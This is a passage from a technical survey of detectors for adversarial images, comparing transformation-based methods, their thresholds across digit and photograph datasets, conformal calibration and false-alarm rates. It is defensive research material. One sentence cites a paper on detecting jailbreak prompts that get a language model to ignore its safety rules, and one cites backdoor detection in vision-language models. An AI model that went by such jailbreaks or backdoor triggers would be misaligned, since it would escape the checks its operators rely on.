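The class-signature detector may be less sensitive to some of these changes because it compares two networks on the same picture. The effect of a new camera cancels out if it moves both lists of distances by the same amount, but not if compression affects the new pictures more than the old ones, as it might with a noisy camera. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas set each threshold on clean images from the dataset they then tested, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

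## Varying the transformation: by image, in combination or at random

A detector that uses one setting for every image misses some attacks. JPEG at quality 92 misses strong FGSM attacks on digits, and the 2 by 2 median filter misses most FGSM attacks on photographs. A detector can instead adjust the transformation to each image, combine several transformations, or choose a setting at random so that an attacker can't plan for it.

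### Choosing the strength from the image itself

Adaptive noise reduction, which Liang and colleagues proposed soon after feature squeezing, rounds pixel values and smooths the picture. The strength of both depends on the image's entropy, a measure of how widely the pixel values are spread. The entropy is −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v), where p(v) is the share of pixels with value v. It is 0 bits if every pixel has the same value and 8 bits if all 256 values are equally common.

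Suppose that 80% of a digit's pixels are black, 10% are white and the rest are spread evenly over 100 shades of grey. The entropy is then about 1.6 bits. A photograph whose pixels are spread evenly over half of the 256 values has an entropy of 7 bits. A single entropy-based rule can therefore give the digit a few levels and the photograph more levels and some smoothing, without anyone specifying the dataset. This fits the results of feature squeezing, where reduction to one bit was the best single filter on digits and the worst on photographs.

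The program has to measure the entropy after the attack, but FGSM changes it only a little. If every pixel moves up or down by the same amount, each original value becomes at most two new values, so the entropy rises by at most 1 bit. The digit's entropy would rise from 1.6 bits to at most 2.6, still far below the photograph's.

The rule is dataset-agnostic in the sense that it stays the same even though the transformation varies. But someone has to choose the entropy cut-offs at which the transformation changes, and digits and photographs differ so much in entropy that almost any cut-off between them would work. Images with entropies in between are a harder test. A product photograph in which 70% of the pixels are the same white and the rest are spread evenly over 100 values has an entropy of 2.9 bits. A rule with a cut-off at 4 bits would treat it like a digit and might destroy the product's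 shading.

Entropy doesn't depend on image size. A CIFAR-10 picture and an ImageNet picture of the same scene can have nearly the same entropy, although a smoothing window of a given pixel size covers far more of the object in the CIFAR-10 picture. A detector therefore can't use entropy to choose the window size for small and large photographs, though it can use entropy to choose between filters for digits and photographs.

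#### A different JPEG quality for each image

The classifier's own outputs can also guide the choice. Nguyen, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Image Processing Operations on Adversarial Noise*, choose a JPEG quality for each ImageNet picture in order to repair it:

1. Classify many compressed and rescaled copies of the image and find the five labels that occur most often.
2. For each of these labels, find the highest quality from 100 down to 40 at which the classifier still gives that label.
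3. Compress the image at the lowest of the qualities found.

They started with clean images that the classifiers labelled correctly and adversarial images that fooled them. They counted a classification as correct if the true label was among the classifier's top five predictions.

| JPEG quality | Clean images labelled correctly | Adversarial images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 98.40% | 77.38% |
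| 80 | 97.17% | 86.24% |
| 60 | 94.97% | 88.46% |
| Chosen for each image | 97.52% | 88.98% |

The procedure usually chose quality 100 for clean images and a quality between 75 and 95 for more than two thirds of the adversarial ones. It beat quality 80 by only 0.4 points on clean images and 2.7 on adversarial ones. The best version of the vote needed 26 copies of each image, a lot of computing for such a small gain.

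### Several transformations and a trained detector

Nguyen and colleagues also built a detector that classifies 38 altered copies of each image, made with 16 JPEG qualities, 10 scales, 8 rotations and 4 strengths of blur. For each copy, it records whether each of the original top five labels keeps its rank. A trained SVM then uses the resulting 190 zeros and ones to classify the image as adversarial or not.

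Different transformations undo different attacks. Of 379 FGSM images that fooled a ResNet-50, 128 still did so after JPEG compression at quality 80, but only 71 after shrinking to 85% of the original size. On clean images, the two transformations produced similar numbers of wrong labels, 18 and 23 per thousand respectively.

Nguyen and colleagues saved every adversarial image as a JPEG file at quality 100 and kept only those that still fooled the classifier, which removed the most fragile attacks from the test. Compressing the images again at quality 100 corrected only 10 of 604 DeepFool images, but quality 80 corrected 572. In the SHIELD tests, which had no such selection, quality 100 undid nearly all the DeepFool attacks.

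The table gives the SVM's accuracy with different groups of copies.

| Transformations | Copies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 4 | 87.35% |
| Rotation | 8 | 89.39% |
| JPEG | 16 | 91.92% |
| Scaling | 10 | 92.32% |
| JPEG and scaling | 26 | 94.04% |
| All four | 38 | 94.20% |

These accuracies look better than they are because the test set had 3,124 adversarial images and only 600 clean ones. Flagging every image as adversarial would give 83.9% accuracy, and the feature squeezing detector scored 84.0% in the same test. The equal error rate is more informative. It is the error rate at the threshold where the share of clean images flagged equals the share of adversarial images missed. The full SVM had an equal error rate of 9.7%, so at that threshold it caught about 90% of the adversarial images and flagged nearly 10% of the clean ones.

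Adding rotation and blur to JPEG and scaling raised the accuracy by 0.16 points, or about six images in the test set, but required twelve more runs of the classifier per image. Most of the benefit came from combining two transformations that work differently.

#### Attacks missing from the training data

The SVM needs labelled examples of attacks, and its results depend on which attacks it is trained on. When Nguyen and colleagues trained it on targeted attacks and tested it on untargeted ones, its accuracy fell to 71.0%, slightly below what flagging every image would have scored. The equal error rate rose only to 15.2%, so the outputs still separated most of the images, but the fixed cut-off of 0.5 was in the wrong place. Training on untargeted attacks and testing on targeted ones gave an accuracy of 94.0%.

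If labelled attacks are available, training a network directly on the images may be more accurate than using transformations. Nguyen and colleagues trained XceptionNet this way, and it reached 99.95% accuracy, or 99.4% when trained only on targeted attacks and tested on untargeted ones. However, they describe re-saving the adversarial images at quality 100 but not the clean ones, so the network may have learned to recognise traces of the extra compression. They also expect it to be easier to attack than their SVM, but report no test of this.

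#### Why training makes a detector specific to one dataset

Tian and colleagues (2018) also trained a detector on a classifier's responses to transformed copies of each image. According to Liu and colleagues, Tian's team rotated the image several times and used the classification results as the detector's inputs.

A detector of this kind that takes the full list of class outputs is hard to move to another dataset. For twenty transformed copies of an image, it would take 200 numbers as input on MNIST, which has ten classes, and 20,000 on ImageNet, which has a thousand, so someone would have to rebuild and retrain it. The transformations also need checking, because a large rotation can turn a 6 into a 9.

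Recording label changes avoids the first problem, since the SVM gets 190 numbers whatever the number of classes. But what those numbers mean still depends on the dataset. On ImageNet, the second to fifth labels are often plausible alternatives, such as related breeds of dog. On MNIST, a classifier that gives one digit a probability of 99% leaves only 1% for the other nine classes, and their order may change after a harmless transformation, so the SVM would probably have to learn a new pattern for digits.

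#### Nine scores in one small network

Liu and colleagues found that each transformation has its own weaknesses when used alone, for example with Inception V3 on ImageNet, so they combined the scores of nine transformations in a detector called AdvJudge. They used the training images to set each transformation's threshold, choosing the value that maximised the detection rate multiplied by the share of clean images passed.

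| Transformation | CW | FGSM | BIM | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 6 bits | 98% | 48% | 6% | 29% |
| Shift by one pixel | 100% | 78% | 32% | 9% |
| Mirror image | 99% | 80% | 41% | 12% |
| Maximum filter | 96% | 71% | 88% | 21% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 93% | 83% | 79% | 27% |

The maximum filter replaces each pixel with the brightest one nearby. It catches most BIM images, which a small shift misses, but it flags more than twice as many clean images as the shift does.

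AdvJudge computes a Kullback-Leibler divergence for each of the nine transformations and passes the nine values to a small network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons. Its AUC was 97%, compared with 90% for the best single transformation. It caught 94% of the adversarial images, and 92% of the images it flagged were adversarial. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 8%. If 10 images in 10,000 were adversarial, AdvJudge would catch about nine of them and raise about 800 false alarms.

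The trained network can also combine the scores in unexpected ways. One CW image that AdvJudge missed had a score of 2.94 under added noise. Clean images averaged 0.39 under Gaussian noise and CW images 3.12, so this score should have looked suspicious. According to the analysis by Liu and colleagues, however, it was the strongest reason for the network to pass the image. Taking the largest score would avoid this problem, but a false alarm from any one transformation would then become a false alarm for the whole detector.

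#### Ten random views of each image

Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, use random transformations instead of a fixed list. Their detector makes ten views of an image with flips, small distortions, brightness changes, blur, masked areas and JPEG compression. It then computes five numbers:

- the share of views whose label differs from the original's;
- the share of views that disagree with the most common label;
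- two measures of how similar the network's internal features are across views, one for an early layer and one for a middle layer;
- the average entropy of the classifier's outputs.

A final classifier uses these numbers to label the image as clean or as one of five kinds of attack, and estimates how uncertain that label is. A separate network is trained on 100,000 generated adversarial images to recognise the kind of attack directly from the image.

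On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, the AUC was 96.1% for FGSM, 94.2% for PGD, 91.0% for patches and 88.3% for geometric changes such as warping. The average across all five kinds of attack was 91.8%. A preliminary test on 128-by-128-pixel ImageNet images gave an AUC of 89.7%. Boughdiri and colleagues did not test MNIST or CIFAR-10, so they did not compare performance on digits and photographs.

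They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the random views, the AUC fell from 92.1% to 88.1%, and without the separate network it fell to 87.5%. The views help, but the system keeps most of its performance without them.

Two points in the description make these results hard to interpret. Boughdiri and colleagues write that the final classifier learned only from clean images, yet it has to distinguish five kinds of attack that it would never have seen. Their published algorithm also doesn't use the separate network's output in the final decision, although removing that network lowers the AUC by 4.6 points.

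### What extra views add

More views reduce the effect of chance. In an invented example, a random transformation changes the label of a clean image 5% of the time and the label of an adversarial image 30% of the time. A detector that uses one view and flags any label change catches 30% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. A detector that uses ten independent views and flags an image when at least three labels change catches 62% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.2%.

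Real images would show a smaller gain. Some clean images lie close to a boundary between classes, so their labels change under many transformations, while some adversarial images keep their labels under nearly all of them. Extra copies give a better estimate of how stable an image is, but they can't separate a stable adversarial image from a stable clean one. This may be why Nguyen and colleagues gained so little from their last twelve copies.

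The costs increase with every view, and the trained detectors also need many adversarial images.

| Detector | Classifier runs per image | Images needed to set it up |
|---|---|---|
| VisionGuard | 2 | Clean and adversarial images for the threshold |
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet version | 4 | Clean images for the threshold, adversarial ones to choose the filters |
| AdvJudge | 10 | 1,440 clean and 1,440 adversarial |
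| AEGIS | 11, plus a separate network | The training set and 100,000 adversarial images |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 39 | 2,800 clean and 16,110 adversarial |

VisionGuard took about 0.08 seconds for its two runs on an ImageNet picture. At the same speed, 39 runs would take about 1.6 seconds. A graphics processor can classify many copies at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Boughdiri and colleagues describe AEGIS as suitable for real-time use but did not measure its speed.

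### Random settings against informed attackers

All these results are for static attackers. Feature squeezing and VisionGuard both propose choosing the settings at random to defend against informed attackers, who would then know the kind of transformation but not the exact setting.

Xu and colleagues tested this on MNIST by making the filter's cut-off between black and white random. When an informed attacker could change the digits without limit, the success rates of three versions of the attack fell from 68%, 44% and 24% to 17%, 16% and 8%.

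This is a large improvement, but the strongest attack still succeeded about once in six attempts. A random cut-off also suits digits well, because few of their pixels lie close to it. On a photograph, each new cut-off would change the picture in many places.

#### A random JPEG quality

The natural way to randomize VisionGuard is to pick the JPEG quality at random, but this also changes the score that VisionGuard compares with its threshold. On ImageNet, for example, the mean score of the CW images was above 0.1 at qualities 75 and 92 but below 0.1 at 98.

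The operator can solve this by comparing each score with the scores of clean images at the same quality. A score would count as suspicious if it was higher than, say, 95% of the clean scores. This requires a set of clean images for every quality in use, or a single set that the operator has compressed at each quality.

After this correction, a detector that picks one of several qualities at random has an AUC equal to the average of their separate AUCs. For qualities 75, 92 and 98, this AUC averages about 90% over the ten attack settings on ImageNet, compared with 95% for quality 92 alone. Picking at random would therefore lower the AUC by about five points against attackers who don't know the detector.

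A narrower range of qualities would have smaller drawbacks, but it would also hide less from an attacker. Qualities 91 and 92 both use a quantisation step of 3 for the average of a brightness block, and their steps for the highest frequency are 18 and 16, so an attack that survives one will probably survive the other. Kantaros and colleagues proposed a randomised version but published no results for it against informed attackers.

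#### TriScore's test against an informed attacker

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) gives the most recent results for a detector that includes a transformation check. The detector combines three signals from the classifier. One summarises its logits, another estimates how easily a small change in its features would alter the label, and the third measures how much its output changes when the image is mirrored or cropped to 90% of its size. The detector gives more weight to whichever signal is unusually high for the image, and it needs only clean images to set up.

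The transformations differ from JPEG compression. Gursoy and Mansard warn that flips and crops may change the labels of digits or readable text. Their tests on adversarial images use ImageNet and four networks. Every threshold in the table flags 5% of clean images, and "missed" means that the classifier mislabeled the image and the detector did not flag it.

| Network | Detected by the transformation check alone, ten static attacks | Missed by the whole detector, one static attack | Missed by the whole detector, informed attack |
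|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.3% | 77.0% | 96.0% |
| RegNet | 8.0% | 44.7% | 97.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 6.3% | 33.2% | 86.5% |
| Swin-T | 6.0% | 16.3% | 99.3% |

The transformation check was already weak against static attackers, flagging only 6–13% of their images compared with 5% of clean ones. Gursoy and Mansard did not test an informed attack on this check alone, so the high rates for the informed attack apply to all three signals together. Combining the check with two other signals did not protect the detector. Swin-T had the best result against the single static attack but the worst against the informed one.

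Among images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, the detector flagged 0.6% of the informed attacks on Swin-T, 2.8% on RegNet and 3.8% on ResNet-50. All three figures are below the 5% false positive rate, so the detector was more likely to flag a clean image than an adversarial one.

These results don't transfer directly to VisionGuard, because JPEG's rounding, unlike a flip or a crop, is not differentiable. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this makes detectors like theirs more robust. But the rounding did not protect JPEG cleaning filters at quality 75, and nobody seems to have shown that it protects detectors any better.

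### What a fixed, public transformation is good for

A publicly known, fixed transformation is useful for detecting adversarial images made without taking it into account, such as those from standard attack software or those made before the detector was in use. It can give an early warning with little computation, as long as the operator has measured its performance on the classifier and the kinds of attack that matter.

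The detector can't establish that an image is safe. The operator rarely knows whether an attacker is informed, so a high detection rate in static tests isn't enough to decide how much to trust an image that raised no alarm. If a wrong label could cause serious harm, the system needs a safeguard that still works when the detector misses the attack, such as a second kind of sensor or a person who checks the decision.

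## Whether one threshold can serve three datasets

A detector can rank images equally well on two datasets and still need a different threshold on each. In this invented example, a detector scores four clean and four adversarial images from each dataset, and the photographs score 100 times as high as the digits.

| | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.008 | 0.006, 0.010, 0.015, 0.018 |
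| Photographs | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 1.8 |

Each dataset has four adversarial and four clean images. In both, the adversarial image scores higher in 15 of the 16 adversarial-clean pairs, so the AUC is 94%. A threshold of 0.009 catches three of the four adversarial digits and flags no clean ones, but it flags all eight photographs. A threshold of 0.9 catches three of the four adversarial photographs and flags no clean ones, but it catches none of the adversarial digits.

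*Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests whether a threshold set on one collection of harmless inputs keeps its false positive rate on another. The paper studies detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules, but the same test would work for images.

Trying the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet thresholds on all three datasets would produce nine false positive rates. Xu and colleagues published only the three for each threshold on the dataset it was chosen for, and Kantaros and colleagues published none for their digital attacks, so any answer about whether one threshold can serve all three datasets is partly inference for these detectors.

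### Why clean images score differently

One cause is the classifier's confidence. Suppose a transformation lowers the top class's logit by 1 relative to all the others. The table shows the effect on an image that starts at the mean confidence in the feature squeezing study.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence on clean images | 99.4% | 92.2% | 75.5% |
| Confidence after the change | 98.4% | 81.2% | 53.1% |
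| L1 score | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The same disturbance gives the ImageNet picture a score about 22 times as high as the digit's. The difference could be larger for a typical digit, because a few unclear digits can lower the mean confidence. A digit classified with 99.99% confidence would score only 0.0003.

The number of classes matters partly because it affects the classifier's confidence. A classifier with 1,000 classes has more plausible alternatives. Having more classes doesn't directly raise the L1 score, because its maximum is 2 for any number of classes. The 2 by 2 median filter needed almost the same threshold on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even though ImageNet has 100 times as many classes.

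A third cause is the damage the transformation does to clean images, which is why one-bit reduction needed thresholds near 2 on photographs. The 2 by 2 median filter lowered accuracy by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST, 5.55 on CIFAR-10 and 4.30 on ImageNet. The greater damage on CIFAR-10 may offset that classifier's higher confidence, which would explain why the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet thresholds are so close.

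The results for bit-depth reduction fit this explanation. Reduction to five bits lowered accuracy by 0.29 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on ImageNet, and the thresholds were 0.33 and 0.35. Reduction to four bits lowered accuracy by 1.73 and 1.70 points, and the thresholds were 0.79 and 0.80. On MNIST, the 3 by 3 median filter lowered accuracy by 0.48 points, more than five-bit reduction did on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but its threshold was only 0.04, probably because the MNIST classifier is more confident.

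Xu and colleagues measured the accuracies, confidences and thresholds, but the causal explanation is an inference. Testing it would require varying confidence and damage separately on the same dataset.

### Moving a threshold between digits and photographs

The threshold used by Feature squeezing's best MNIST detector, 0.0029, would flag many clean photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image at 92% confidence would exceed it if the transformation changed the logit gap by just 0.02, and an ImageNet image at 75% confidence would exceed it with a change of 0.008. The exact share of clean photographs flagged is unknown, and those that the classifier labels with near certainty might still pass.

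Applying a threshold of about 1.2, set on photographs, to MNIST would do less harm. Xu and colleagues plotted their best detectors' scores, which peaked near 0 for clean images and near 2 for adversarial ones on all three datasets. A threshold of 1.2 lies between the peaks, so it should still catch many attacks on digits and raise fewer false alarms than MNIST's own threshold.

A threshold of 1.2 would miss some attacks on MNIST. At a threshold of 0.0029, the MNIST detector caught 91% and 94% of the images from the two targeted L0 versions of CW. The one-bit filter restored the correct label for none of these images, and the median filter did so for only 39% and 36%. The model's average confidence in the wrong label was 99.99%, so a score above 1.2 requires that label's probability to fall to about 40% or less. Detection of these attacks could therefore drop to around 40%, although it would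 be higher if the filters often changed one wrong label to another.

A higher threshold also makes it easier for an attacker who knows about the detector to evade it. Xu and colleagues report that an attack by He and colleagues always succeeded against an earlier MNIST version of feature squeezing with a threshold of 0.3076. The same kind of attack succeeded 68% of the time against the version with a threshold of 0.0029. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to both the lower threshold and a different classifier, so it is unclear how much the threshold contributed.

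This asymmetry may not hold for VisionGuard, because Kullback-Leibler scores depend more strongly on confidence. Suppose compression swaps a two-class classifier's two output probabilities. At 99% confidence, the L1 score is 1.96 and the Kullback-Leibler score is 4.50. At 75% confidence, they are 1.00 and 0.55. A Kullback-Leibler threshold of 1 would catch only the first swap.

### Setting the threshold from clean images

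An operator can set a threshold for a new dataset using only clean images from it. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does this for models that process both images and text, because the operator can't know in advance what attacks will look like.

The usual procedure comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that control error rates without assuming a particular distribution of scores:

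1. Run the detector on n clean images and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
2. Choose a false positive rate a and compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. Use the k-th score as the threshold and flag any image that scores higher.

For 500 images and a rate of 5%, (n + 1)(1 − a) is 475.95, so k is 476. A new clean image is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined order. The detector flags it if it lands in the top 25, which has a probability of 25/501, or 4.99%. Ties between scores can only lower this probability.

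The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so new calibration images would give a somewhat different error rate (*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, 2021). *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the exact distribution of this rate when there are no ties, which for 500 calibration images is Beta(25, 476). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a formula for its standard deviation, which is close to √(a(1 − a)/(n + 2)) for a target false positive rate a and n calibration images.

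| Clean images | k | Average false positive rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 5.00% | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 96 | 4.95% | 2.1 points |
| 500 | 476 | 4.99% | 1.0 point |
| 5,000 | 4,751 | 5.00% | 0.3 points |

Setting a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate takes at least 19 images, but with only 19 the threshold is the highest score in the sample, which makes it unreliable. With 500 images, the actual rate will usually be between 3% and 7%.

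This assumes that the calibration images and later clean images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. That holds for random draws from the same source but not for digits and photographs, so calibrating on MNIST gives no guarantee for CIFAR-10, however many digits the operator uses.

#### The rates that feature squeezing achieved

Xu and colleagues applied nearly the same rule to about 500 clean images from MNIST, 550 from CIFAR-10 and 450 from ImageNet. On the other half of each collection, the false positive rates were 3.98%, 4.93% and 8.33%.

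Both the threshold and the measurement vary by chance, so the results have a combined standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 rates are well within the expected range. A rate as high as ImageNet's would occur in roughly one random split in forty, which is unusual but not implausible with three datasets. Because the split was random, there is no particular reason to suspect that the two halves differ.

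The detection rate on ImageNet was 85.94%, but the measured false positive rate was 8.33%, above the 5% target. A threshold that met that target on the test half would have been higher and might have caught fewer attacks.

#### When the clean images change

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests calibration for a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. The detector was calibrated on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images to flag 5% of clean images. It flagged 279 of another 5,000, or 5.58%, which is within the range expected by chance.

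The same paper also tests five changed distributions of clean images. Setting a new threshold on clean images from each distribution brought the false positive rates to between 4.50% and 5.36%, without changing the rest of the detector. The paper concludes that operators need representative clean data from the setting where the detector will run, and that larger changes may require refitting other parts of the detector.

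### What changes when known attacks set the threshold

VisionGuard's published rule uses adversarial images as well as clean ones to choose the threshold that comes closest to perfect detection with no false positives, so the threshold depends on which attacks the operator tries.

Suppose clean scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Two attacks produce scores with the same spread, but the stronger attack's scores average 3 higher than the clean scores and the weaker attack's average 1 higher. VisionGuard sets the threshold halfway between the clean and adversarial averages.

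| Attack | VisionGuard's rule: false positives | VisionGuard's rule: detection | 5% rule: false positives | 5% rule: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signal | 7% | 93% | 5% | 91% |
| Weak signal | 31% | 69% | 5% | 26% |

Setting the threshold with the weaker attack raises false positives from 7% to 31% on the same clean images. The rule based on clean images keeps the false positive rate at 5% but does not guarantee any particular detection rate. An operator with examples of likely attacks can still use them to measure the detection rate at that threshold.

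A threshold set to reach a fixed detection rate can flag many clean images as adversarial. For TriScore, Gursoy and Mansard report the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of adversarial ImageNet images. Averaged over ten static attacks, it was between 71% and 89%, depending on the network.

### Rescaling scores and confidence

Dividing the photograph scores by 100 would solve the problem in the invented example. A more general method is to subtract the mean clean score and divide by the standard deviation, which gives a z-score. Gursoy and Mansard use at most 5,000 clean images to do this for TriScore's three signals, so that they can combine signals measured in different units.

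A shared z-score threshold would flag the same share of clean images on every dataset if the clean scores had distributions of the same shape, but the shapes may differ. Suppose 4% of clean digits and 20% of clean photographs score 1 and the rest score 0. The scores of 1 become z-scores of 4.9 for digits and 2.0 for photographs. A shared threshold of 1.5 then flags 4% of the digits and 20% of the photographs, while a threshold of 3 flags 4% of the digits and none of the photographs.

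Setting the threshold as a percentile avoids this problem and would also let a detector vary its JPEG quality. The detector would flag any image that scores higher than 95% of clean images from the same dataset. The 95% is the same for every dataset, but the score it corresponds to must be set separately using clean images from each one.

Calibrating the classifier seems less promising. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides the logits by a temperature, as MagNet does, but sets the temperature so that confidence matches accuracy. In the feature squeezing study, perfect calibration would widen the gap between datasets by raising mean confidence on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 95% and lowering it on ImageNet from 75% to about 69%.

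An operator could instead choose temperatures that give all three classifiers the same mean confidence, and use the rescaled outputs only for detection. That would remove one cause of the different scores, but the damage from the transformation would remain. Nobody seems to have tested whether this method, or z-scores, would give feature squeezing or VisionGuard a common threshold on the three datasets.

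Thresholds sometimes carry over in other settings. *HalluProbe* (2026) describes a way to detect backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) in models that process images and text. Against an attack called BadNet, the best thresholds for three models were 0.026, 0.023 and 0.025, and using one model's threshold on another hardly affected accuracy. Thresholds also carried over between attacks on the same model. But these comparisons changed the model or the attack, so they don't test whether a threshold carries over between digits and photographs.

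### How many alarms are real

Even a well-calibrated threshold can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches 85% of adversarial images and flags 5% of clean ones will raise 50,080 alarms in a million images, of which 85, or about 0.17%, are real. At the 8.33% false positive rate that feature squeezing had on ImageNet, the share would fall to 0.10%. An AUC of 94% or 95% doesn't reflect this, because AUC doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

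*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) tests detectors of unusual events in surveillance video at ten frames per second, or 36,000 frames an hour. At thresholds that caught 90% of abnormal frames, the median number of false alarms per hour was 26,406 when the training and test data came from the same dataset and 32,456 when they came from different ones. The second figure is about 90% of all frames, so across datasets the detectors ranked abnormal frames above normal ones no better than chance, which a new threshold couldn't fix.

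Lowering the false positive rate helps, but the detector then misses more attacks. When Xu and colleagues matched feature squeezing to MagNet's false positive rates (0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10), detection of successful attacks fell from 98% to 79% on MNIST and from 85% to 62% on CIFAR-10. Even then, if one image in 10,000 were an attack, only about 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 detector's alarms would be real.

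For half the flagged images to be adversarial at 85% detection, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0085%. The conformal rule needs at least 11,763 clean images to set a threshold for a rate that low, more than the 10,000 in the MNIST test set.
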